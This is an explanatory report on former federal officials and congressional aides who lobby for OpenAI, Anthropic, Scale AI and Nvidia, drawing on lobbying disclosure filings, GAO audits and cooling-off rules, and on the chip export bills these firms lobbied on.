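# Former federal officials and congressional staff who lobby for AI labs and chipmakers

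## How federal filings identify former officials who lobby

AI developers and chip companies pay people to lobby Congress, the White House and federal agencies, and many of those lobbyists once worked for the government. This movement between government jobs and jobs that seek to influence government is usually called the revolving door. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, and Nvidia, which designs AI chips, together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an article from the reporting division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. That was 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. POGO counted about $37 million for the three companies since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

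Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, put Meta's spending alone at $5.9 million for the same quarter. The industry also spends money on elections through super PACs. In April, Fortune (2026) quoted an estimate that major AI players were putting almost $200 million into these groups for the 2026 midterms. Part of the lobbying money pays for people who have worked in government. Members of Congress and aides who become lobbyists bring institutional knowledge, policy expertise and valuable networks, according to LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff.

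Two main public records show which offices lobbyists came from, though both are easy to misread. The first is the reports that lobbyists and their employers file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA). The second is Revolving Door, a database of careers compiled by OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics.

### Who has to register, and which past jobs count

Under the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a paid person counts as a lobbyist for a client only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. A lobbying contact is a call, letter, email or conversation with a covered official on the client's behalf. Lobbying activities include these contacts and the research and planning behind them.

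The same person must meet both the time test and the contact test to count as a lobbyist. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House give the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One spends 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying and makes some contacts; the other spends 25 percent and makes none. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm need not register for that client, however much it earns. Small amounts of lobbying are also exempt. A company with its own lobbyists need not register if it spends no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, and an outside firm need not register for a client that pays it no more than $3,500 a quarter. Those amounts took effect in January 2025 and will next be adjusted on January 1, 2029, according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements*. No large AI company will fall below these thresholds. The time and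 contact tests matter more, since a former official who advises on strategy and leaves the calls to others may never appear on a form.

For anyone who does appear, the registrant must state any covered position, meaning a past job in Congress or the executive branch that the LDA requires a lobbyist to disclose. The net is wide for Congress and much narrower for the executive branch. On the congressional side it takes in members, elected officers and the employees of members, committees and leadership offices, down to the most junior. On the executive side it takes in:

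- the president, the vice president and the staff of the Executive Office of the President
- officials on the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for cabinet secretaries and other top officials
- generals, admirals and others in the uniformed services at pay grade O-7 or above
- Schedule C employees, who are political appointees in confidential or policy jobs

Members of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top layer of managers, fall outside the definition unless they also fit one of those categories. A career manager in the service could therefore spend ten years on export controls, the federal rules on which goods (including advanced AI chips) companies may sell to which countries, and then join a chipmaker as a registered lobbyist. That manager could properly leave the field blank, although someone who had answered phones for a representative for a year would have to fill it in.

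A registrant must list a lobbyist's covered position only if the lobbyist held it in the twenty years before first lobbying for that client. Until 2008 the period was two years, according to *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the latest annual audit by the Government Accountability Office. Because the period is counted separately for each client, a registrant may have to list an old job on one client's form but not on another's. Some registrants list more than they have to. LegiList, a website that compiles lobbying filings, shows a House job for Brian Peters of Anthropic that ended in October 2003. Anthropic's first lobbying report dates from 2024, so its twenty-year period starts no earlier than 2004.

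### The registration and the quarterly report

For each new lobbying engagement, the filer has 45 days to submit a registration (LD-1) that lists the client, the first lobbyists, their covered positions and the subjects they expect to lobby on. The filer must then submit a report (LD-2) within 20 days of the end of each quarter. It lists the money involved (rounded to the nearest $10,000), the issues, the houses of Congress and agencies contacted, and the people who lobbied. When a lobbyist joins an account later, the filer adds the name and any covered positions to the next quarterly report.

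A company lists its in-house lobbyists on its own forms. An outside lobbying firm files separately for each client and lists its own people in those filings. Anthropic's report therefore names only some of its lobbyists. The others appear in filings by the firms it hires, such as Fierce Government Relations.

The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House tell companies with in-house lobbyists to include everything they pay to outside firms in their own totals, so adding the firms' reported income counts the same dollars twice. POGO's growth rate implies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter of 2026. For the same quarter, Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reported that the two AI developers spent $3.17 million, including $1.97 million by Anthropic, and that Nvidia spent less than Anthropic. Those figures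 put the three companies' total below $5.2 million. Different treatment of outside fees could explain why POGO's figure is higher, though other causes are possible.

A company's reported lobbying total also includes spending on people it does not list as lobbyists. If a chief executive flies to Washington to see a Pentagon official about a contract but spends too little time on lobbying to count as a lobbyist, the company reports the cost of the trip but not the executive's name.

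Filers list their lobbyists under issue codes, which are three-letter labels for broad subjects, such as TRD for trade or DEF for defense. They don't list them under each bill, so a filing can reveal little about who lobbied on which bill. In its in-house report for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported $1.56 million in expenses and used three codes: CPI (computer industry), SCI (science and technology) and DEF. It entered the same long description under the first two, covering subjects from export controls and AI procurement to a children's online safety bill and the Census Bureau's budget. The defense entry is a shortened version. All seven lobbyists appear under all three codes, and each code has the same three bodies contacted: the House, the Senate and the White House Office.

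One of the seven had served as a president's liaison to the Senate. He may now lobby senators for Anthropic, but the filing doesn't confirm it. These records usually don't show which bills each person worked on, only that the person was listed as lobbying for a company in a given quarter under a code that included a given bill.

### Three of seven, or seven of seven

The same Anthropic report could mislead readers more seriously about how many of its lobbyists are former officials or congressional staff. Anthropic marked three of its seven lobbyists as new and listed a covered position for each of them, Anthony Cimino, Benjamin Merkel and Justin Maturo. The field is empty for the other four, Mary Croghan, Leah Harrelson Graham, Jared Powell and Brian Peters. A reader who relied on this document alone would conclude that three of Anthropic's seven in-house lobbyists, or 43 percent, had held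 covered positions.

All seven lobbyists on Anthropic's report have held covered positions, according to LegiList, which also draws on the company's earlier filings. The report omitted nothing that Anthropic was required to disclose. GAO explains that a filer has to disclose a lobbyist's covered position only once per client, either on the registration or on the first quarterly report that adds the lobbyist. After that, the field can stay blank for as long as the person keeps lobbying for that client. An empty field on a quarterly report can therefore mean either that the lobbyist held no covered position or that an earlier filing disclosed it, and readers need the older filings to determine which.

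An analyst who reads only the current form will also misread trends, because a company that hires several former aides in one quarter will seem to have lost them in the next.

Compilations fix this problem but can include people who no longer lobby for the client. LegiList's table includes Rachel Appleton, whom Anthropic did not name in its report for the first quarter of 2026. Treating the whole table as the current roster would include her and give a count of eight of eight. The news organization ProPublica runs a similar compilation, and its editors caution on the *Lobbying Relationship* pages that the people shown may no longer work on the account and that one lobbyist may appear twice under two spellings. It is safer to take the names from the latest quarterly report, then trace each one to the first filing that listed that person for that client.

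### What OpenSecrets adds

OpenSecrets does much of this tracing itself, and it looks beyond the lobbying forms. Its Revolving Door database draws on government, news and other sources, according to *When One Administration Ends, Where Do All Those Top Officials Go?*, the National Press Foundation's account of a briefing that OpenSecrets staff gave to reporters. When the database was new, Rampton wrote that it covered anyone who had worked both as a lobbyist and for the federal government.

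That definition is much wider than the legal one. It has no test of rank, so the career manager in the export-controls example would belong in the database but have nothing to declare under the LDA. It also does not mention a twenty-year limit. And it includes people who moved from a lobbying firm into an agency, whose government service may have come after the lobbying in question.

The share of "revolvers" from OpenSecrets and the share of covered positions from the filings measure different things and should not be combined into one series. If OpenSecrets lists a government job that is missing from the registration, the most likely explanations are that the job was not a covered position, was held too long ago to require disclosure, or was disclosed on an earlier form. An omission is worth considering only after these have been ruled out. The filing is better evidence of what a company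 declared, while OpenSecrets is a better starting point for tracing a person's whole career, with each job then checked against another source.

### How often the filings are wrong

In an audit published on June 30, 2026, GAO estimated that about 22 percent of quarterly reports may not have properly disclosed their lobbyists' covered positions, with a margin of error of up to 9 percentage points.

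GAO's auditors drew a random sample of 101 reports from about 71,500 filed for the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. Before each interview, they looked up the lobbyists' work histories on the firms' websites and on LegiStorm. They also looked for covered positions on the original registration or on the first report that added the lobbyist, because later reports, such as Anthropic's, may not repeat them. If a lobbyist appeared to have held a covered position that no form disclosed, they asked for an explanation. GAO says it cannot be certain that it found every covered position, so the true rate of nondisclosure could be somewhat higher.

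The rate was 21 percent in the previous GAO audit and 23 percent in the GAO audit of reports from mid-2022 to mid-2023. Roll Call (2022) reported 35 percent for the audit published that year. GAO's samples are small, and it found no statistically significant change. Of the 95 lobbyists who answered GAO's question about compliance, 85 called it very easy or somewhat easy.

The 22 percent is the share of reports missing a position for at least one lobbyist. The 101 reports in the sample listed 247 lobbyists, so if each faulty report had a single omission, roughly one lobbyist in eleven would be affected. This rough estimate is more useful to a reader of a roster than the share of faulty reports. The sample spans all industries, and the audit gives no separate rate for AI or chip companies.

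Lobbyists face little pressure from enforcement. They amended nine of the sampled reports after GAO raised possible omissions and other errors, and such amendments seem to be the normal remedy. The US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, which enforces the LDA, did not tell GAO of any civil or criminal action against a lobbyist under the law in 2025. Its caseload consists of people who failed to file reports at all.

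Fierce Government Relations' *Lobbying Registration* (2025) for Anthropic, effective November 1, 2025, contains a doubtful entry. It lists the same covered positions for two of its six lobbyists, Kirk Blalock and Kirsten Chadwick: confidential assistant to the secretary of education, special assistant to the president, and deputy director of public liaison at the White House. The two may have held the same posts at different times, or someone may have copied a line while filling in the form. The entries carry no dates, so checking each person's biography is the way to find out. Until then, a count of former officials can include both of them, but a table of who worked in which office should flag the entries.

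The second is a blank covered-position entry for Nikhil Dhingra on The Vogel Group's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) for Nvidia, effective August 5, 2025. ProPublica shows a filing for another client that lists a Nikhil Dhingra, possibly the same person, as "Intern, House of Representatives". Even if he is the same person, the blank may be correct, because GAO describes the congressional jobs that count as paid staff jobs, and many internships are unpaid. Filers differ on whether to list internships. Anthropic, for example, listed two in the House for Justin Maturo. The documents do not support treating the blank as a hidden government job.

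### Cooling-off periods

Former officials may usually start lobbying soon after they leave government, within limits. A federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 207, sets cooling-off periods during which some of them may not lobby certain offices. The length of the period and the offices it covers depend on the person's former job.

| Former job | Length | Whom the person may not lobby |
|---|---|---|
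| Senator | Two years | Either house of Congress |
| House member | One year | Either house of Congress |
| Senior Senate aide | One year | The whole Senate |
| Senior House aide | One year | The former member's office, committee or leadership group |
| Senior executive official | One year | The former department or agency |
| Cabinet secretary and others of the highest rank | Two years | The former department, plus top officials across the executive branch |

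Congressional aides count as "senior" and fall under the ban if they earned at least 75 percent of a member's salary for at least 60 days in their last year on the job. Members earn $174,000, so the threshold is $130,500, and aides below it have no cooling-off period. Former executive officials are also permanently barred from lobbying the government over a specific matter, such as a contract or a lawsuit, in which they took part personally and substantially.

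The one-year lobbying bans restrict Senate aides much more than House aides. A well-paid aide who leaves a House member's office in January can lobby the other 434 offices in February, while a Senate aide on the same pay cannot lobby any senator for a year. Both can lobby the executive branch immediately. Both can also advise their new colleagues on whom to call and what to say, because the bans cover only contacts made to influence officials. Dan Auble, a senior researcher at OpenSecrets, told reporters that former lawmakers can work around the restrictions by keeping their lobbying below certain thresholds, according to the National Press Foundation.

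The filings are almost useless for checking whether a lobbyist has broken these rules. They omit past salaries, and filers list the "House of Representatives" as a whole, not the offices their lobbyists contacted. A recent departure date beside a lobbyist's name therefore does not indicate a violation.

Presidents can add stricter terms for their own appointees through an ethics pledge. President Biden's January 2021 pledge lengthened the one-year wait for senior executive officials to two years. President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, in an order that did not replace it.

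## Former officials lobbying for OpenAI, Anthropic and Scale AI

Most of the registered lobbyists for OpenAI, Anthropic and Scale AI once worked in Congress or the executive branch. (Scale AI labels data for training AI models and sells AI services to the Pentagon and intelligence agencies.) Three in-house rosters and nine from outside firms, dated from September 2023 to the second quarter of 2026, list 51 lobbyists for the three companies. Of these, 43 had held covered positions: 9 of 11 for OpenAI, 19 of 21 for Anthropic and 15 of 19 for Scale AI. Some people on the older rosters may have moved on, and the count omits several other firms that have lobbied for these companies, including DLA Piper, Mercury and Ballard Partners.

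### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the fourth quarter of 2025 lists four in-house lobbyists: Chan Park, Matt Rimkunas, Justin Oswald and Meghan Dorn. The covered-position field, for past government jobs, is blank for all four, which is normal when a company has disclosed those jobs before. Legis1, a company that sells news and data about Congress, profiled the same team one quarter earlier. It described Park as a former general counsel for the Senate Judiciary Committee, Rimkunas as a former deputy chief of staff to Senator Lindsey Graham, Oswald as a former chief of staff to Representative Grace Meng, and Dorn as a former Senate Foreign Relations Committee staffer.

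Legis1 gives no dates for these jobs and doesn't say which filings it used. Its profile is reasonable evidence of where the four worked, but it doesn't show when OpenAI first declared the jobs or how it described them. According to Legis1, OpenAI began lobbying the federal government in November 2023, so any original entries should be in filings from then on.

The fourth-quarter report lists all four lobbyists under two issue codes, computer industry and science and technology, but only Dorn and Rimkunas under the third, copyright. Park's past work seems the closest match for copyright, since the Judiciary Committee handles it and held a hearing in July 2025 on AI companies' use of copyrighted works. Park and Oswald may also have lobbied on copyright, because OpenAI mentions it in its description of the computer industry work, where both are listed.

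The team contacted the House, the Senate and the White House. It also contacted the Commerce and Labor departments on issues filed under the science code. In the report, OpenAI listed broad subjects such as cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy but named no bills. It disclosed similar subjects in the second quarter of 2026, when it spent $1.2 million on lobbying, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

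These reports cover only OpenAI OpCo, the operating company, so they omit the $150,000 of lobbying that OpenAI's nonprofit arm reported in the second quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out*, 2025).

OpenAI's outside firms have included people from both parties' leadership offices. Akin Gump Strauss Hauer & Feld's *Lobbying Registration* (2023), effective November 21, 2023, lists four lobbyists, three of them with covered positions:

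- Ed Pagano was chief of staff to Senator Patrick Leahy and then, from 2012 to 2014, the White House's liaison to the Senate.
- Reginald Babin was chief counsel to Senator Chuck Schumer until 2022. Schumer was the majority leader when OpenAI hired the firm.
- Casey Higgins advised House Speaker Paul Ryan on policy and trade until January 2019.

The field is blank for the fourth, Hans Rickhoff.

Hogan Lovells' *Lobbying Registration* (2024), effective January 11, 2024, lists one lobbyist, Norm Coleman, a senator from 2003 to 2009. Miller Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* (2024) took effect on November 11, 2024, six days after the presidential election. It lists Jonathan Hiler, who had been Vice President Mike Pence's director of legislative affairs and, before that, Senator Tom Cotton's legislative director. It lists no past government position for the firm's other lobbyist, Jeffrey Miller.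 The timing suggests that OpenAI was preparing for a Republican administration, though the form doesn't include a reason for the hire.

A second former member of Congress, former Representative Cheri Bustos, works for Mercury Public Affairs. Congress.wiki, a site that compiles lobbying filings, lists her on Mercury's work for OpenAI, along with Jonathan Pyatt and Nicholas Bustos.

Payments help to show which of these engagements are still active. In a profile of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group with no connection to the OpenSecrets database, compiled what OpenAI paid each firm:

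| Firm | 2023–2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Miller Strategies | $680,000 | $150,000 |
| Akin | $640,000 | $80,000 |
| DLA Piper | $590,000 | $50,000 |
| Mercury | $120,000 | $50,000 |
| Hogan Lovells | $20,000 | None listed |

Hogan Lovells appears to have stopped working for OpenAI, although only a termination report would confirm it. The other four firms were still working for OpenAI in early 2026. By the end of 2025, Miller Strategies had earned more than Akin, despite starting a year later.

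ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists Tony Samp, a former senior policy adviser to Senator Martin Heinrich, under an older engagement. The filings mention the CREATE AI Act of 2023, which Heinrich sponsored. This is the closest link between a past job and a bill, but the filings also mention bills by three other members and don't show whether Samp ever contacted Heinrich's office.

### Anthropic

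Anthropic reported $100,000 of lobbying in the first quarter of 2024, according to LegiList, and nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for that quarter lists the same seven in-house lobbyists as the previous report. This time every covered-position field is blank, although all seven have held such positions.

The second-quarter report also shows more about who works on which issues. Anthropic again listed all seven people under the computer, science and defense codes, but it added four narrower codes and listed only part of the team under each.

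| Lobbyist | Past government work | Narrower codes, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony Cimino | House Financial Services Committee, 2007–12 | Health, consumer safety, energy, labor |
| Mary Croghan | Department of Housing and Urban Development, 2019–21; White House Office of Cabinet Affairs, 2020 | None |
| Leah Harrelson Graham | White House, from 2003; Commerce Department, 2005–07 | Health, consumer safety, labor |
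| Justin Maturo | Offices of Representatives Johnson, Takano and Tran, between 2011 and 2026; Defense Department, 2024–25 | Energy, labor |
| Benjamin Merkel | Office of Senator Patty Murray, 2012–24; White House liaison to the Senate, 2024–25 | Labor |
| Brian Peters | Office of Representative Jay Inslee, from 2001 | None |
| Jared Powell | Offices of Representatives Cathy McMorris Rodgers, until 2024, and Lee, 2024–25 | Health, energy, labor |

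Merkel, Maturo and Peters worked for Democrats, while Powell, Croghan and Graham worked for Republican members or administrations. Cimino's entry names only a committee. Powell's codes fit a past job fairly well. Powell was chief of staff to McMorris Rodgers, who during the last part of that time chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles energy and health bills.

Anthropic entered two child safety bills, the KIDS Act and the GUARD Act, under the consumer safety code and listed only Graham and Cimino there, so they are the most likely to have handled those bills. But it also entered both bills under the computer code, where it listed all seven names, so the others may have worked on them too.

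Anthropic's descriptions are much more specific than OpenAI's. The second-quarter report lists twelve numbered bills, including three related to export controls or chip security: the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. It also covers distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Other entries concern defense procurement, the "acceptable use policy" that governs what the military may do with AI, and the effects of AI on jobs. The report doesn't include Anthropic's position on any of the bills.

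In the second quarter, Anthropic's in-house team added the Commerce and Treasury departments to its contacts. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, and the company's models went offline while it tried to negotiate, Axios reported. Some of the new contacts may have been about the controls, but the form doesn't give the date or subject of any contact.

Neither quarter's report lists the Defense Department, even though both include defense procurement and the company was in a public dispute with the Pentagon. People from Anthropic may still have spoken to the Pentagon, because the list covers only contacts by the company's registered lobbyists. It would omit talks held by unregistered executives and contacts by outside firms.

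#### What the filings show about Justin Maturo

Anthropic's report for the first quarter of 2026 lists Maturo as a lobbyist and shows that Maturo's job as deputy chief of staff to Representative Tran ended that January.

This can be lawful. No cooling-off period applied if Maturo earned less than the $130,500 threshold for senior aides. Otherwise, Maturo cannot lobby Tran's office until January 2027 but can lobby the rest of the House, the Senate and the White House.

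The filing doesn't list Maturo's pay or the House offices that Anthropic's lobbyists contacted. The House publishes staff salaries, so a researcher could check whether the restriction applied, but no comparable public record shows which offices a lobbyist called. Nothing in the filing suggests that Maturo broke the rule.

Powell left Representative Lee's office in April 2025. Anthropic did not mark Powell as new in its report for the first quarter of 2026, so Powell must have been on an earlier report. The same pay test and one-office limit would have applied to Powell.

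#### Anthropic's outside firms

Anthropic hired at least four outside lobbying firms between 2025 and March 2026. One of them, Fierce Government Relations, listed covered positions for all six of its lobbyists in November 2025. Jake Vreeburg had worked for the National Security Council, the House Republican Conference and Representative Elise Stefanik, and Patrick Clifton was a special assistant to President Trump from 2017 to 2019. The list may overstate how recent the firm's government experience is. The entries for Kirk Blalock and Kirsten Chadwick are identical, and Kate Hull's entry names two senators, Tim Hutchinson and Bill Cohen, who had both left the Senate by January 2003. Jobs in their offices are too old to require disclosure for a client that the firm took on in 2025.

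Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid's *Lobbying Registration* (2026), effective December 17, 2025, lists covered positions for two of four lobbyists. David Peluso was chief of staff to McMorris Rodgers, so two of her former chiefs of staff have lobbied for Anthropic. Adam Hechavarria was legislative director to Senators Todd Young and Kelly Ayotte. The field is blank for Lisa Kountoupes and Lori Denham, two of the firm's name partners.

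All four lobbyists on Aquia Group's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the fourth quarter of 2025 have covered positions:

- Stoney Burke was chief of staff to Representative Will Hurd.
- Austin Agrella was Hurd's legislative director, worked in the White House, and was parliamentarian of the House Appropriations Committee until 2024.
- Sarah Burke was deputy staff director of the House Energy and Commerce Committee until 2025.
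- Ryan Dattilo was chief counsel for antitrust and bankruptcy on the Senate Judiciary Committee until 2021.

The firm lobbied on export controls, AI procurement standards and the GAIN AI Act. It reported $240,000 in fees across four filings, according to Congress.wiki's *Anthropic, PBC*.

AI labs lobbied on antitrust in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gold. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an exemption from antitrust liability so that they can slow development together. Aquia's report is no evidence that Dattilo, whose background might seem relevant, worked on the exemption. The report covers a period at least six months before that quarter and doesn't mention antitrust.

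Anthropic hired Ballard Partners during its dispute with the Pentagon over safeguards on the military's use of its models. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk on March 4, 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The designation prevents the Pentagon and its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their operations. The Pentagon said the next day that it had formally notified the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It's Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

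Anthropic hired Ballard Partners within days of the dispute, according to a Bloomberg report that Ben's Bites reposted under a headline calling Ballard "a lobbying firm with strong Trump administration ties." The timing makes the dispute the obvious explanation for the hire. But a lobbyist can know a president's aides well without ever having worked in government, in which case the covered-position field would be blank.

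### Scale AI

Scale AI relies much more on outside lobbyists. Legis1 counted 38 active lobbyists for the company in August 2026 and put its lobbying spending over the previous four quarters at $3.15 million. Scale AI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter of that year lists only three in-house lobbyists, Max Fenkell, Ariel Marshall and Jonathan Van Buren.

All three lobbyists are former congressional staff. Marshall worked for Senator Jeanne Shaheen from 2015 to 2023, then became chief of staff to the Energy Department's under secretary for science and innovation. Van Buren worked for four Indiana Republicans, most recently Representative Erin Houchin. The form lists no previous government job for Fenkell, but Legis1 identifies Fenkell as a former legislative director for Representative Mark Sanford.

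Legis1 also listed Alexander Hunt Davis, a former parliamentarian of the House Appropriations Committee, on the in-house team for the second quarter of 2025. Davis is not on the 2026 report and shouldn't be counted as a current lobbyist. Agrella, who lobbied for Anthropic through Aquia, once held the same committee post.

Scale AI's in-house team lobbied on AI provisions in defense policy and spending bills, on science and intelligence policy, and on the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to use AI in scientific research. The Energy Department is the only agency the team reported contacting. Marshall's past job is closely related to that work, but the covered-position field for Marshall is blank in the energy entry, though it is filled in under three other codes on the same form.

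Cornerstone Government Affairs' *Lobbying Registration* (2023), effective September 1, 2023, lists covered positions for eight of its eleven lobbyists. Anthony Lazarski worked for the Senate Armed Services Committee, Heather Molino was a staff director for the House Intelligence Committee, and William Smith was staff director of the House Appropriations Committee. The other five had mostly worked in members' personal offices.

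S-3 Group (2025) filed a report for the fourth quarter of 2024 that lists its client as "Scale", a California company that makes AI applications, and defense appropriations as the only issue. The client is almost certainly Scale AI, because Legis1 names S-3 among Scale AI's firms. All four lobbyists on the report had held covered government positions. John Scofield, Martin Delgado and Chanda Betourney had worked for the House or Senate appropriations committees, and Olivia Kurtz had been chief of staff to Senator Susan Collins.

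Scale AI changed one of its smaller lobbying firms in the summer of 2026. SHW Partners' *Lobbying Registration* (2025), effective July 1, 2025, lists one lobbyist, Jason Miller, with no covered position. According to Legis1, Miller was an aide to Representative Ric Keller in the two Congresses that ran from 2001 to January 2005. That was more than twenty years before the registration took effect, so the blank covered-position field appears to be correct. SHW ended the engagement in a filing on July 27, 2026. A month later, VM Group registered Phil MacNaughton Jr. and Chris Vieson to lobby for Scale AI on defense.

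The backgrounds of Scale AI's outside lobbyists match its defense business. Of the twelve lobbyists at Cornerstone and S-3 who had held covered positions, six had worked for an armed services, intelligence or appropriations committee. The three firms lobbying for Anthropic with published positions, Fierce, Kountoupes Denham and Aquia, also have twelve such lobbyists in total, but only Agrella had worked for one of those committees.

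The match is weaker than it first appears. None of the three S-3 lobbyists who worked on appropriations lists work for the defense subcommittee, which writes the Pentagon's spending bill. Delgado, for example, handled agriculture, military construction and veterans' affairs. In the first quarter of 2026, the only in-house lobbyist listed under the intelligence code was Fenkell, whose only known government job was in Sanford's office.

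## Former officials lobbying for Nvidia and other chipmakers

Four of Nvidia's five in-house lobbyists have held covered positions. Nvidia listed the same five in the first and second quarters of 2026: Stewart Barber, Zachary Isakowitz, Flynn Rico-Johnson, David Shahoulian and Ned Finkle. It signed the second-quarter *Lobbying Report* on July 18.

Nvidia repeats its lobbyists' past government jobs in every quarterly report, which the law doesn't require, so a reader can count them from a single form. Because Nvidia does this, the blank beside Finkle's name probably means that Finkle has no covered position to disclose. A blank on Anthropic's reports is weaker evidence of that.

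### Nvidia's in-house lobbyists

The table shows the government jobs listed on Nvidia's form alongside the earlier lobbying work that Legis1 found. The CHIPS Act is the 2022 law that subsidizes chip manufacturing in the United States.

| Lobbyist | Past government jobs | Earlier lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Stewart Barber | Office of Senator Saxby Chambliss, 2010–13; Office of the US Trade Representative, 2017–19; White House, 2019–21 | Intel, on export controls and the CHIPS Act |
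| Zachary Isakowitz | Treasury Department, 2017–21; office of Representative Michael McCaul, 2021–23 | Semiconductor Industry Association, on supply chain security |
| Flynn Rico-Johnson | Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar, 2015–18; First Responder Network Authority, 2018–19; office of Representative Doris Matsui, 2019–24; Federal Communications Commission (FCC), 2024–25 | None listed |
| David Shahoulian | House Judiciary Committee and Representative Zoe Lofgren, 2007–14 and 2017–21; Department of Homeland Security, 2014–17 and 2021 | Intel, on the CHIPS Act |
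| Ned Finkle | None listed | None listed |

Barber and Isakowitz worked for Republicans, and Rico-Johnson and Shahoulian for Democrats. Shahoulian was an assistant secretary of homeland security, and Rico-Johnson was Matsui's deputy chief of staff.

None of the four lists a job at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that oversees export controls. The closest are Barber's job at the Trade Representative's office and Isakowitz's at the Treasury, part of which was under the official responsible for terrorism and financial intelligence. Rico-Johnson worked for the First Responder Network Authority, a Commerce Department body that oversees a communications network for emergency services. According to the dates on Nvidia's form, none of the four was working for a federal agency in October 2022, when the Commerce Department issued its first broad controls on AI chips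 for China.

Isakowitz was working for McCaul, who became chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2023. That year, according to the news magazine The Wire China, McCaul published a review accusing the bureau of too often putting the commercial interests of individual companies ahead of national security. Isakowitz left in October 2023. Nvidia's form lists Isakowitz in McCaul's own office, not on the committee's staff, and doesn't show that Isakowitz had any role in the review.

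Much of the team's experience with chip policy seems to have come from industry. Barber and Shahoulian had lobbied for Intel, and Isakowitz for the trade association that Nvidia belongs to. A count of covered positions doesn't include this experience, though it may be more useful to Nvidia than a few years in a senator's office.

Rico-Johnson left the FCC in June 2025. If a one-year cooling-off period applied, it restricted Rico-Johnson from lobbying the FCC. Nvidia did not report contacting the agency in the first half of 2026.

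### The chip export bills

Nvidia listed all five people under each of its five issue codes (trade, energy, labor, computer industry and defense), so its report doesn't show who handles which issue. It named specific legislation only under trade, where it listed three chip bills and the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027, along with changes to export regulations.

- **The Chip Security Act** would require companies to verify the location of exported AI chips, to prevent smuggling.
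- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips. It would also block sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months.
- **The Remote Access Security Act** would extend export controls to the remote use of chips, as when a Chinese company rents computing power in a data center abroad.

The first two are close to passing as part of the defense bill. Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that it was one of three export control measures senators added to the bill that month. The others appear to be the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to match US controls on chipmaking equipment. The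 Remote Access Security Act does not seem to be among the three.

By November 12, House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus in Congress for limits on chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled support for the measures on December 3 (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text of the defense authorization bill. Congress has passed such a bill every year for more than half a century, so any measure in the final text is very likely to become law.

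#### What Nvidia wants

Companies don't have to state in their lobbying reports whether they support a bill. Anthropic also lobbied on the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, but the reports don't show whether the two companies were on the same side.

Nvidia's position is clearest on an earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to US customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reports that Nvidia and the White House opposed it. Lawmakers left it out of the previous defense bill in December 2025, which Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called a massive win for the company.

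Nvidia's win on the GAIN AI Act, which failed in 2025, is hard to credit to its lobbyists' government backgrounds. The company had the same five in-house lobbyists that year and in the first half of 2026, before the new measures advanced. The White House's opposition explains the act's failure at least as well. The Wire China also reported that Nvidia's lobbyists had struggled in Washington and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had more success dealing directly with President Trump. In August 2025 the administration lifted a ban on sales of one Nvidia chip to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

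It is reasonable to guess that Nvidia opposes the AI OVERWATCH Act. Huang has repeatedly argued that keeping access to China is strategically important and that restrictions could help foreign competitors (Chowdhry, 2026, *NVIDIA Hires Former Intel Executive Bruce Andrews To Lead Government Affairs*). Nvidia has also publicly opposed broad regulations. In January 2025, Finkle, then vice president of government affairs, condemned the Biden administration's worldwide rules on AI chip exports as a "regulatory morass."

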